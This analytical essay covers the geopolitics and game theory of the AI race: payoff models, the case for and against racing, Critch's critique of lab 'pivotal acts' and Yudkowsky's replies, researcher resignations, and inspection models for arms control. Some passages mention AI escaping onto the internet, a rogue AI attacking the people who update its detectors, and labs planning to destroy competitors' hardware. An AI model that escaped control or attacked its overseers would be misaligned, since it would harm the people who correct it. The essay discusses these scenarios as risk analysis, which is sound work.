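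*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, shows that it could be either. In the report's model, two countries each choose a baseline programme or an accelerated one. The first to develop AGI gets a payoff of *A* and the other gets *B*. A country that stays at the baseline while its rival accelerates has a probability *x*, below one half, of being first. If either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*, which represents dangers such as losing control of the AI.

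A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) on average and loses *c*. If *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.3, the gain is 1.6. When *c* is 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. When *c* is 3, neither will want to change course if both are holding back, but a race is stable too, because a country whose rival accelerates loses *c* whatever it does. The gap between *A* and *B* represents enmity. If each country expects the winner to show restraint and raises its estimate of *B* from 2 to 6, the gain falls to 0.8, and a *c* of 1 is enough to make mutual restraint stable.

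Abraham and colleagues also consider a longer race in which countries earn something from AI along the way and stick to their choice until AGI arrives. With *c* at 1 and a 10 per cent chance that AGI arrives in each round, mutual restraint is stable if countries earn at least 0.07 more per round from steady development than they would by accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, the difference must be at least 0.6. Countries that think AGI is close therefore have less reason to be patient. Today's AI market probably rewards speed, and if so, these earnings make restraint harder.

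In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept the racing advocates' premise that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, but argue that this makes a race very dangerous. Rivals would have reason to attack the project, a system stronger than any army might escape control, and the few people in charge of it could overpower their own government. They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 if both countries hold back, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. By the trust-threshold formula, a country with these payoffs should hold back if it sees more than about an 11 per cent chance that its rival will too.

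That threshold is so low because they rate being left behind as only slightly worse than a race. If a government feared conquest enough to rate holding back alone at −98, the threshold would be about 93 per cent. Another of their examples shows how much the answer depends on such ratings. In it, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control, but that if it abstains there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it. If it considers a Chinese victory as bad as extinction, it goes ahead. If it considers a Chinese victory only a third as bad, and leaves aside the chance that China loses control, the 20 per cent risk counts for less than 7 per cent, which is below the 10 per cent risk of going ahead, so it should abstain.

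The newest of these models, by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, lets a disaster be much worse than losing to a rival. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − *W* and an uncontrolled superintelligence −*C*, where *C* can be above 1. *W*, the winner's advantage, corresponds to enmity. A country can pause, which removes the risk, or race, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins. When the two countries are equally capable, *W* is 1 and there is little uncertainty about the technology, the paper's formulas give three outcomes:

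- If *C* is below about 1.6, both countries race.
- If *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses only if it expects the other to pause.
- If *C* is above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races.

If *W* falls to 0.7, the two boundaries drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. Less fear of the winner makes a pause possible even when a disaster would be less harmful. A "pause" in this model is only a delay to make the AI safe, after which one of the countries still builds it, so the result doesn't apply to a permanent ban.

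Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly. Their evidence, mostly from 2023 to 2025, includes open letters, opinion polls, President Biden's executive order on AI safety and new government safety institutes. More recently, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) found in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the Trump administration had shown little concern about whether superintelligence would have the goals its makers intend. The American government, at least, doesn't seem to be moving steadily towards the values of *C* at which it would pause.

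*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) gives the strongest formal argument that races continue anyway. In Tan's model, the race is already under way and a catastrophe hurts winner and loser equally, so its size doesn't affect whether a country prefers deploying its AI first to coming second. The same can happen in the example of caution and haste. If any victory, by either side and at any speed, carries a 30 per cent chance of disaster, haste is better at any enmity above zero. Lowering the value of a disaster from 0 to −1,000 reduces the expected value of both choices by 300, so haste is still better.

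This works only if a country's own haste doesn't add to the danger. In the original example, haste raises the chance of disaster from 10 to 22 per cent, and caution is the better choice even at full enmity if the value of a disaster is below −0.5. Tan's result fits a country that is sure its rival will soon deploy an equally dangerous system. One of Tan's remedies is to share the prize, which makes coming second less frightening. A believable promise of restraint would have the same effect.

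So the models disagree mainly about one payoff: what a country gets by racing while its rival holds back.

| Source | Racing alone compared with both holding back | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Racing view, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it | Better (4 against 3) | Both race |
| Abraham and colleagues | Better if the gain from being first exceeds the shared cost | Both race if it is better; otherwise it depends on trust |
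| *The Manhattan Trap* | Much worse (2 against 10) | Depends on trust |
| Roussel and colleagues | Better unless loss of control is costly enough | Both race, it depends on trust, or both pause |
| Tan | Not considered, because the rival is already racing | Both race |

This payoff depends on how bad a disaster would be, how much more likely haste makes it, and how the winner would treat the loser. No model can determine it, and governments have very little evidence on any of the three factors.

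### The case for racing

If a rival would abuse decisive AI, slowing down is dangerous. A government that won with such AI could abolish elections, watch everyone and put down any revolt, and it might never lose power. If a careful developer slows down, the AI still gets built, possibly by someone else. In the example, a cautious developer's rival has a 60 per cent chance of winning. Someone who thinks permanent tyranny would be worse than a disaster has an enmity above 1. At *e* = 1.5, haste is worth 0.24 and caution only 0.09.

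Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions behind this position: AGI is feasible soon, it would bring a decisive strategic advantage, a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage, and someone else is racing or likely to. They add that advocates can accept that AI is dangerous and still want to hurry. Researchers may need very capable systems, both to study and to help them work on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend. If so, slowing AI would also slow safety research. Aligned AGI could also cure diseases and make people richer, which is a reason to hurry even without a rival.

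Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in 2024 that a country well ahead of its rivals can use some of its lead to work on alignment at the most dangerous stage, whereas one with a competitor close behind can't. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports this argument. When capabilities are public in the model, the leader's safety rises with Δ, its lead over the follower, so anything that slows the follower without slowing the leader makes the outcome safer.

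### What the critics reply

In an October 2026 paper, Rendall and colleagues argue that a race carries three risks for the United States: it could lose, it could provoke a war, or everyone could lose control of the AI. They think Aschenbrenner doesn't explain how a lead would produce safety. He seems to assume that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, and that Washington could then intimidate or disarm China at an acceptable cost. He also assumes that the American government would want to spend its lead on safety. A government that has told its voters it must win at all costs may find it hard to stop when it is ahead.

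The lead may also be too short to use for safety work. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. Test scores are an imperfect measure of a lead, but a lead of a few months would leave little time to solve alignment. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team with a small lead takes hardly any safety precautions when enmity between the rivals is high.

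An American victory could also lead to dictatorship at home. Katzke and Futerman point out that an AI able to overpower foreign armies would give whoever controls it the same advantage over Congress, the courts and the American military. This risk lowers the value of winning. If a safe American victory has a one in five chance of ending in dictatorship, and that outcome is worth nothing, the victory is worth 0.8 on average instead of 1. In the example, hurrying then makes sense only if a rival's safe win is worth less than 0.27, down from 0.33. The change is small, so people who are confident that a rival would be a tyrant will still want to hurry.

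The most important reply is to the fourth assumption, that the rival will race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified if the other side is certain to race, but they think this is not certain and depends partly on what one's own side does. A country that starts a crash programme to beat its rival gives the rival a reason to start one too.

These critics are a small group. Dung is an author of three of the papers discussed here, and two of his co-authors on the moratorium paper work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked separately. On the other side, AI companies that warn about China also benefit from light regulation.

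### Is China racing for the same goal?

Rendall and colleagues find it far from clear that China is racing to superintelligence. They don't see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and China's public statements and actions don't obviously suggest that it is trying to get there before the United States. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that claims of such a race come almost entirely from "US-associated actors", many of them in the technology industry. The United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has repeatedly loosened its export controls and allowed Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

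Some evidence points the other way. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with over $53 billion of investment. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, took this as proof that an American moratorium would give China the advantage. Alibaba's plan isn't the Chinese government's, but the government's public behaviour is also weak evidence about a programme it would want to hide. The evidence shows at most that China has companies aiming at superintelligence and no visible national crash programme to reach it first.

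Rendall and colleagues' main worry is that the belief that the winner of the AI race will dominate the world could be self-fulfilling. President Trump has put it as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If American officials announce this belief, Chinese officials have reason to raise their estimate of how bad an American victory would be for them, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity.

The same fear already appears in American arguments against safety rules. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that a country must give up oversight to win. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but it did not become law. Its supporters warned that the United States would lose to China without it. In a speech at a Paris summit that year, Vice President Vance said that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off"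 and warned of authoritarian regimes using AI against other countries. OpenAI told the government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030".

These statements show that fear of China is a useful argument in Washington, but not how much of the deregulation that fear caused. Companies and politicians who disliked regulation for other reasons would have said much the same. Abiri thinks the argument persists partly because it suits them.

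A country can also make a race less dangerous without trusting its rival. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues propose sharing solutions to alignment in the same way, since no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. In the example, if shared research cuts the chance that a hasty rival's victory ends in disaster from 30 to 10 per cent, the level of enmity at which hurrying becomes worthwhile rises from 0.57 to 0.67. A team whose enmity lies between those figures would no longer have a reason to hurry, even if its opinion of the rival's intentions stayed the same.

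## Plans to act alone and their effect on hiring and relations between labs

Competitors may fear a lab's victory because of what it plans to do afterward. The most alarming plan is a pivotal act in which the lab uses the first powerful AI to shut down every other AI project by force. Around 2022, some people worried about AI safety thought a careful lab would be right to do this. Andrew Critch, who shared their worry, replied that the intention alone does harm, years before the lab has an AI capable of carrying it out.

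### How an intention does harm

Critch (2022), in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, asks readers to imagine running a lab with such a plan. One day its AI might wipe competitors' data, send tiny robots to destroy their chips, or demonstrate a weapon and order them to stop. Until then the lab has to hire people and get on with other organisations, and Critch expects the plan to make both difficult:

1. The lab needs staff who accept, or at least tolerate, "a highly adversarial stance toward the rest of the world".
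2. Such people distrust neighbouring organisations and work badly with them, so those organisations stop wanting to help.
3. As the lab grows, its people no longer all know one another. New recruits who question the plan look like possible defectors, and distrust spreads inside the lab too.
4. Some staff leave for other companies, and word of the plan goes with them.
5. Competitors learn that the lab is willing to invade their property. They fear losing any say over the future, and they fear for their own safety, since an attack on their hardware could go wrong and hurt them. They become desperate to get there first and take more risks.

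Critch adds that if the lab did get a powerful AI, its staff would feel pressure to use it before competitors could defend themselves, and might do something rash.

Step 4 requires only a few indiscreet people. If each person who leaves has an independent 5 per cent chance of telling a competitor about the plan, the chance that a competitor has heard of it is 40 per cent after ten people leave and 92 per cent after fifty.

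A plan to act against competitors may not make it harder for a lab to hire. Armies and spy agencies find plenty of recruits for adversarial work. Thousands of scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, and historians usually name only one, Joseph Rotblat, who left for reasons of conscience. But those scientists were working for their government during a war, whereas a company that planned to break into its competitors' computers would be asking its staff to commit crimes. Theodore Hall, a young physicist on the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos, also leaked information about the bomb to the Soviet Union, and he explained decades later that he had feared an American monopoly on it.

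### Who should hold the emergency switch

Critch had heard dozens of people argue for pivotal acts, at least a dozen of them seriously. He accepts their premises that AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully, and that if other projects continue after the first lab builds a safe AGI, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. But he denies that the first lab should therefore destroy everyone else's hardware, because it doesn't have to solve the problem alone. Well before the lab builds AGI, its systems will probably do things that surprise people. The lab can show these to neutral and influential outsiders, who may then help regulate the technology.

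He agrees that humanity should develop ways to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, such as when an AI has escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country is building AGI unsafely. An electromagnetic pulse, which disables electronics, would do less damage than bombs. But he disagrees that the labs building AGI should be the ones planning to make such weapons, a separate idea that the advocates conflate with the first.

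In a second post two months later, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch calls his alternative a *pivotal process*, in which many institutions take separate steps that together bring about a change large enough to put the world on a safer course. His example is an "AI immune system" that makes the whole internet much more secure and uses a network of pulse emitters to shut down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one lab imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies designed the emitters and installed them in their own jurisdictions.

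Critch thinks a pivotal process is safer because the world doesn't change all at once, and more practical because nobody has to fear that a single lab is about to remake the world. The lab also avoids hiring many people who are willing to break laws for the greater good. Its chief executive would have to worry that one of them might steal a copy of the AI and use it against the company. Critch doesn't predict that humanity will manage the coordination a pivotal process needs.

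### Is the distributed version any gentler?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the most prominent advocate of pivotal acts, replied under the second post. He and Critch agree that anything powerful enough to stop all other AGI projects is too powerful to be harmless. Yudkowsky's stock example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that run most AI, and he says he chose it to be frank about how frightening such acts are.

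He thinks the AI immune system would be just as frightening if Critch described it properly. "It's easy for things to sound less scary when they're vague," he wrote. In his view, someone would have to monitor every computer in the world and control the emitters. He asked what violence they would use against countries that refused to submit, and whether they would kill political leaders who resisted.

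Other readers raised practical problems. A hardware and software engineer suspected that a pulse emitter would in practice be a kind of warhead, so a false alarm would mean firing a missile, perhaps from the United States into China. Another reader pointed out that nobody knows how to detect a rogue AI. A crude detector would either shut down computers that weren't running one or miss some that were. A good detector would need constant updates as AI changed, and a rogue AI could attack the people who wrote the updates.

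Yudkowsky is largely right about the future system. Critch had asked readers to assume it would work, and a network able to stop every dangerous AI would need a great deal of coercion, whoever ran it. The closest comparison is the effort to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. Dozens of governments share that work through inspections and export controls, but they also impose sanctions, and some have bombed reactors.

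Even so, Critch's claim about the present still holds. A company that learns of a competitor's secret plan to burn its chips has had no say in the plan and can't tell when it will happen, whereas a government that negotiates over an immune system can object to its terms, inspect the emitters and control those on its own soil. Countries outside the agreement would still have reason for fear, and if China were one of them, the agreement could provoke the race Critch wants to avoid. If only countries that couldn't build AGI were excluded, leaving them in fear would be unjust but would not start a race.

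### If institutions will not act

Another reader objected that "Humanity should do X" isn't a plan. Advocates of pivotal acts imagine a world in which they worry about extinction and most organisations don't. Telling them that the job belongs to the United Nations doesn't help if they can't persuade the United Nations to do it. Critch supposed that the advocates had overlooked outside help, but on this view they just expect less of it than he does. Governments had not even managed to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them, which should be a much easier problem.

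The same reader agreed with Critch that advocating aggressive unilateral action does harm, so the objection concerns only whether the alternative would work. But the two questions are connected, because a known plan to use force makes others less willing to cooperate, and their lack of cooperation is supposed to justify the plan. Suppose institutions have a 20 per cent chance of solving the problem, and the plan halves that chance by making everyone more suspicious. To make up for the loss, the pivotal act must succeed in more than 11 per cent of the cases where institutions fail. If institutions had started with only a 2 per cent chance, the act would need to succeed in just over 1 per cent of those cases. These numbers are invented and leave out the extra danger from competitors who hurry, but they show why pessimists about government find pivotal acts attractive.

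Events since 2022 have supported Critch's optimism more than his critics expected, at least inside the industry. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of competing AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request for the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. Signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pivotal processes would have to begin with something like this, with people at rival companies publicly agreeing on a danger and asking a government to help with it. But the signatories asked only for the tools to slow down and didn't promise to use them. They also noted that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

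### Should people stop talking about pivotal acts?

Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but objected to Critch making pivotal acts disreputable. He argued that even someone who sees only a 10 per cent chance that humanity will need a pivotal act should want people to be ready for it, because a lab that has never felt able to discuss the subject may rush into a bad plan at the last minute. He also expected careful labs to be slower than careless ones already, so adding partners and committees could be fatal. He compared this to the early months of the Covid pandemic, when the American drug regulator blocked faulty tests, which prevented some harm but caused more by leaving people without tests.

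One of Bensinger's opponents in the discussion put the chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution at 2 to 5 per cent. Bensinger gave a pivotal process the same chance, assuming that something does save the future. He proposed a bargain in which each side would publicly take the other's preferred approach seriously while stating how unlikely it thought that approach was to be the solution.

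His argument about preparation is good, and it even helps with Critch's worry about rash behaviour. But it supports open discussion, while Critch's chain of consequences starts with a lab that intends to carry out a pivotal act. DeepMind has no reason to hurry if a university researcher works out what a pivotal act would involve, but it does if the same document is on the desk of a competitor's chief executive. The distinction between discussion and intention isn't always clear, because labs recruit from the community that holds the discussion. Another commenter also warned that if many people in AI safety advocate pivotal acts, the officials and executives they need to influence will trust all of them less.

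Shunning plans to act alone also makes labs' denials of them less credible, a drawback neither man dwells on. If everyone knows that admitting to such a plan would ruin a lab's reputation, a lab that has one will deny it, so competitors learn very little from the denials of labs that don't.

### Would the lab's AI decide anyway?

Another reply is that a lab's present intentions hardly matter, because a lab that builds an aligned AGI will ask it what to do. Whatever the lab had planned, the AGI will talk it into a pivotal act if one is necessary and out of one if it would be a mistake. Competitors can foresee this, so the lab's attitude today shouldn't affect how fast they race.

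As a prediction about the act itself, this depends on whether the lab asks the AI for advice and listens to it, and on what the AI is aligned with. An AI that serves its owners' goals might tell owners who want to dominate the industry how best to do so. A lab that has spent years hiring people for their willingness to use force is likely to ask which method of attack would work, without asking whether to attack. In reply to a critic, the commenter granted that a pivotal process might succeed before anyone has AGI, in which case there would be no AI to consult. But the commenter thought a crash programme to solve the technical problem had much better odds.

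The inference about competitors fails even if the prediction is right. Competitors can't check whether the lab's AI is aligned, or with whose values. If they believe that any lab would carry out a pivotal act once its AI advised it, they should find today's promises less reassuring and fear every lab, including those that sincerely reject the idea now. Recruits and governments also have to decide which labs to work with before there is an AGI to ask.

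### Two labs founded out of distrust

No major lab has announced a plan for a pivotal act, and Critch noted in 2022 that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't seem to believe in such acts, so nobody can test his predictions directly. But the labs' history shows how founders and researchers react when they distrust what a lab will do with powerful AI.

OpenAI began partly as a reaction to DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was coming anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". In February 2016 Musk complained of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy" and told his colleagues to pay whatever it took to get the best people. In September 2017 OpenAI's co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Musk that they shared his fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis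 Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, but objected that Musk's proposed terms could let him become a dictator himself. These emails became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

These emails are strong evidence for the last step of Critch's argument, in which fear of another lab leads to racing, because the founders wrote them at the time and for one another. However, both sides in the lawsuit later had reasons to choose which ones to publicise. The emails don't show that DeepMind planned to rule anything. Musk feared it because of his opinion of Hassabis and Google, so a lab can't prevent such fears simply by having no plan to use force.

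The emails also show ordinary competition for staff. In December 2015 Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone joining OpenAI, and asked Musk whether he could raise their pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The recruits may have shared the founders' fear of Google, but Altman didn't think this fear would be enough to keep them.

Distrust then split OpenAI when a group of senior staff led by Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, left around the end of 2020 to found Anthropic. OpenAI announced that the new project would probably focus less on products and more on research. Amodei has since said that arguing with someone else's vision for a company is unproductive, and that it is better to leave with people one trusts and pursue one's own vision. According to ABC7 Chicago's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, Anthropic has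 presented itself ever since as the more responsible and safety-minded of the leading companies. So the founders of both labs responded to distrust by adding a competitor, which makes disaster more likely in most versions of Armstrong and colleagues' race model.

### Researchers who left

Of the departures, Yao Shunyu's best fits Critch's first step, because he left partly over Anthropic's adversarial stance towards China. Yao, a physicist, moved to Google DeepMind in September 2025 after less than a year at Anthropic. That month Anthropic had stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership, and its statement referred to adversarial nations. In a blog post, Yao attributed about 40 per cent of his decision to the company's "anti-China statements" and the rest to other reasons. He thought most of his colleagues also disagreed with the statements, but he saw no way to stay.

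Jacob Coxon's case, a year later, bears more directly on decisive AI. Coxon had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On 8 September 2026, he announced that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Huxiu's *Anthropic研究员辞职 批评AI安全竞赛 两家公司均未负责任行事* (2026), a Chinese news report, he had moved to Anthropic because it took safety more seriously. He found that it understood the risk better than OpenAI but kept going because it feared someone else would reach superintelligence first. He then left the AI industry. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

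Coxon's resignation shows how widely and quickly departing staff can spread what they know. In his posts, he wrote that executives who speak carefully to the press express fear in private, and ABC7 Chicago reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. He accused the labs of recklessness and didn't say that either meant to attack the other. But if Anthropic had been planning a pivotal act and he had known about it, the plan could have become public just as quickly.

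Google DeepMind had the largest dispute of 2026, over a classified contract with the Pentagon. According to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, more than 600 Google employees publicly asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to reject the contract, and the company signed it a few hours later. DeepMind's British staff then began campaigning for what would be the first union at a leading AI lab (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*).

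Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher, had spent months trying to prevent the deal. He collected about 250 signatures for an internal petition and wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms ruling out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Hassabis passed the proposal to senior policy staff, but nothing came of it. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), he says he couldn't in good conscience stay after Google accepted a contract without those restrictions. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had once thought of DeepMind as a "dream company", resigned in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) contrasts her with researchers who quit because they feared AI might turn against humanity. She objected mainly to Google's existing military work for the United States and Israel, though her farewell letter also condemned the race to deploy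 AI agents.

The departures of Turner and Liguori show that some researchers will give up a very desirable job over how others will use their work. Neither was reacting to a plan for decisive AI, but a pivotal act would presumably trouble such people more than a contract does. Google wasn't deterred, though. In 2018 it had let a Pentagon contract called Project Maven lapse after staff protested, and Fortune (2026) judged that employees' power had waned since then. Critch argues that a company with an aggressive plan loses staff and trust, but a company that expects a large enough gain may decide to accept those losses.

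How much resignations hurt a company also depends on who leaves. Turner guessed that Google would care little about losing a hundred ordinary research engineers but might listen to ten stars, or even one. He had in mind Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had pledged in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. Dean left a few months after the deal. Turner was glad but found no public information linking the departure to the contract, so the most prominent exit of the year can't be counted as a protest.

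### What makes researchers join or stay

Resignations give a lopsided picture, because people who leave in protest publish essays and people who stay usually don't. Resignations also don't show how many researchers never applied. Surveys would help, but nobody seems to have asked researchers how they would feel about joining a lab that meant to stop all the others. Existing surveys cover different questions. In 2020, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology asked 160 American AI professionals about working with the Pentagon. About a quarter felt negative about it and the rest were positive or neutral, so a lab that took on military work could still recruit from most of the field, at least as it was in 2020.

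Data on job moves suggest that a lab's mission can attract staff as well as repel them. The venture capital firm SignalFire calculated in 2025 that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI. It also found that Anthropic kept 80 per cent of its staff for at least two years, compared with 67 per cent at OpenAI. Anthropic's reputation for safety may explain part of this, as may its rapid growth, its pay and the popularity of its products with programmers.

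A lab that planned a pivotal act would also attract some people, since anyone who thinks extinction is likely and governments can't prevent it might consider the lab the only place worth working. Critch's first step would then be less of an obstacle to hiring and more of a danger afterwards, because the lab would fill up with people who are comfortable with force and sure of their own judgment. But the lab would have good reason to tell only the recruits it trusted, so most applicants couldn't consider the plan when choosing where to work.

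## Why expected uses lead to secrecy, and what secrecy does to trust

A lab that planned a pivotal act would hide the plan. Companies and governments with no such plan also hide much of their AI work, partly because of how they expect others to use or react to it. Their rivals then have to guess what is hidden.

### Reasons to hide and reasons to show

The most obvious reason to hide an AI system is to keep a lead, since competitors who know which methods work can skip the ones that don't. Another is to prevent theft. A spy who copies a model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model behaves, gets the system for a tiny fraction of what it cost to build. A government may also fear provoking a rival. If the rival would sabotage any project that seemed close to AI with a decisive advantage, the government is safer keeping its project secret until it is too late to sabotage.

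Secrecy can be dangerous even when it succeeds. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that China will keep pace with an American superintelligence project if it can spy on it, and may attack if it can't. They doubt that such a project could stay secret, because outsiders can watch its electricity use, construction, suppliers and researchers. Very tight security might also put off talented staff, and gathering the work in one place would make the project easier to destroy.

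Countries also have reasons to reveal their AI capabilities. A weapon can't deter rivals who don't know it exists. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) uses the example of the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will end all life if anyone attacks, but doesn't tell the Americans. Showing strength also wins partners, because countries tend to side with the likely winner (Holmes, 2020, *Article Review 145*). And a country whose AI is weaker than its rivals fear can reassure them by letting them inspect it.

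Green and Long study capabilities that may stop working once the opponent learns of them. A new tank still works after the opponent has read about it, but a method of disabling missiles through a software flaw doesn't, because the opponent can fix the flaw. Their later article, *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), concludes that a state is more likely to reveal such a capability if the state could replace it, and if the opponent would struggle to respond.

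The United States first concealed and later revealed its ability to track Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s, it kept the ability secret because it had few other ways to get such good warning of a major war and thought the Soviet Union could easily fix the weakness. A spy ring eventually gave the secret away, and the Soviet navy moved its submarines closer to home. By the 1980s, the United States had recovered some of the ability and believed the Soviets would have real trouble building quieter submarines, so admirals discussed it openly in Congress. Long said in *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities*, a 2021 International Security podcast, that the United States wanted Moscow to see American industrial power as a "mountain" too high to climb.

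By the same reasoning, a government whose AI had found security flaws in a rival's command network would keep them secret, because the rival could patch them in days. It could safely boast about its data centres, which take years to match. It could also reveal a capability but mislead rivals about how it works, as the United States apparently did in the 1980s when it let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft worked but fed them false information about the technology.

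Revealing powerful AI to deter a rival does little to reassure it. The display makes the leader look closer to a decisive advantage but gives the rival no evidence of how the leader would use that advantage.

### Why inspections fail even when both sides want a deal

Countries rarely agree to limit their arms, even though arms races are expensive and both sides would save money. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) think the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, can't be the whole one, because enough inspections would expose the cheating. The problem with letting inspectors in is that they would see other things as well.

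A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, shows how this can rule out a deal. One country promises not to build a weapon and the other inspects it. The first country gets 4 from keeping the promise, 10 from cheating successfully and nothing if the inspectors catch it. If they catch cheating with probability *d*, cheating is worth 10(1 − *d*) on average, so the country will keep its promise only if *d* is at least 60 per cent. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement.

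The inspecting country gets 6 from keeping the agreement. Attacking would be worth 2 if it had no inspectors in the other country. But inspectors see bases, stocks and weak points, and more thorough inspections show them more. Suppose inspections that catch a share *d* of cheating raise the value of attacking to 2 + 5*d*. The inspecting country still prefers peace while *d* is below 80 per cent, so inspections that catch between 60 and 80 per cent of cheating satisfy both sides.

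Now suppose the banned weapon would be built next to the country's most important secrets, so that attacking is worth 2 + 10*d*. The inspecting country prefers peace only while *d* is below 40 per cent. This limit, the security requirement, is lower than the 60 per cent needed for transparency. Any inspection good enough to prevent cheating would therefore lead the inspecting country to attack, so the countries sign no deal, even though both would prefer one to an arms race.

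Sometimes a country can watch its rival without permission, so the rival's secrecy doesn't prevent an agreement. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them. They never agreed on limits for armies and air forces. France wanted inspections, but Britain feared they would reveal how little it had in store, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

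Iraq, one of Coe and Vaynman's cases, had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, above all at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that both concealed the programmes and protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, so he had good reason to keep inspectors away from his bodyguards. Senior American officials took his refusals as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

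Better-designed inspections can help. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it couldn't accept them itself. The treaty the superpowers eventually signed relied on narrower inspections. At one factory, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the gate was the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

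Other scholars blame domestic politics for the failure of arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block agreements only because intrusive monitoring is risky. This seems too simple, since some hawks would oppose even a perfectly monitored treaty. Coe and Vaynman also have less evidence from the Soviet side, whose internal discussions are harder to find. But British and American officials did write down the fears the theory predicts, in very different decades.

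If inspections revealed only whether a country was complying, a deal would always be possible in the model, even over a weapon that would quickly shift the balance of power, such as decisive AI. The inspecting country would learn of any cheating at once, so it would be no worse off than if it had never signed. However, the model assumes that a country makes only modest progress between inspections. If an AI's abilities jumped overnight, the agreement might no longer matter by the time inspectors arrived.

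### What an AI inspection would give away

Suppose a company wants to prove that its model can't hunt submarines. A foreign tester would have to question the model at length, and perhaps train it further to see whether the skill was dormant. The answers could help the tester's country build a similar model by *distillation*, which means training one model on another's outputs. Inspecting the training process would reveal more, such as which data the company chose and how it saved computing power. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) lists exposing sensitive information and advancing a rival's AI among the risks of joint safety work. Even then, the tester would know only about the model it tested, and the company might have another that can hunt submarines.

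Katzke and Futerman accept that the trade-off probably rules out arms control for AI in general. They draw on Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023), which examines how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply it is integrated into the economy and the armed forces. Both factors make arms control difficult for AI, because the same model can draft contracts and plan air raids, and almost everyone will use it.

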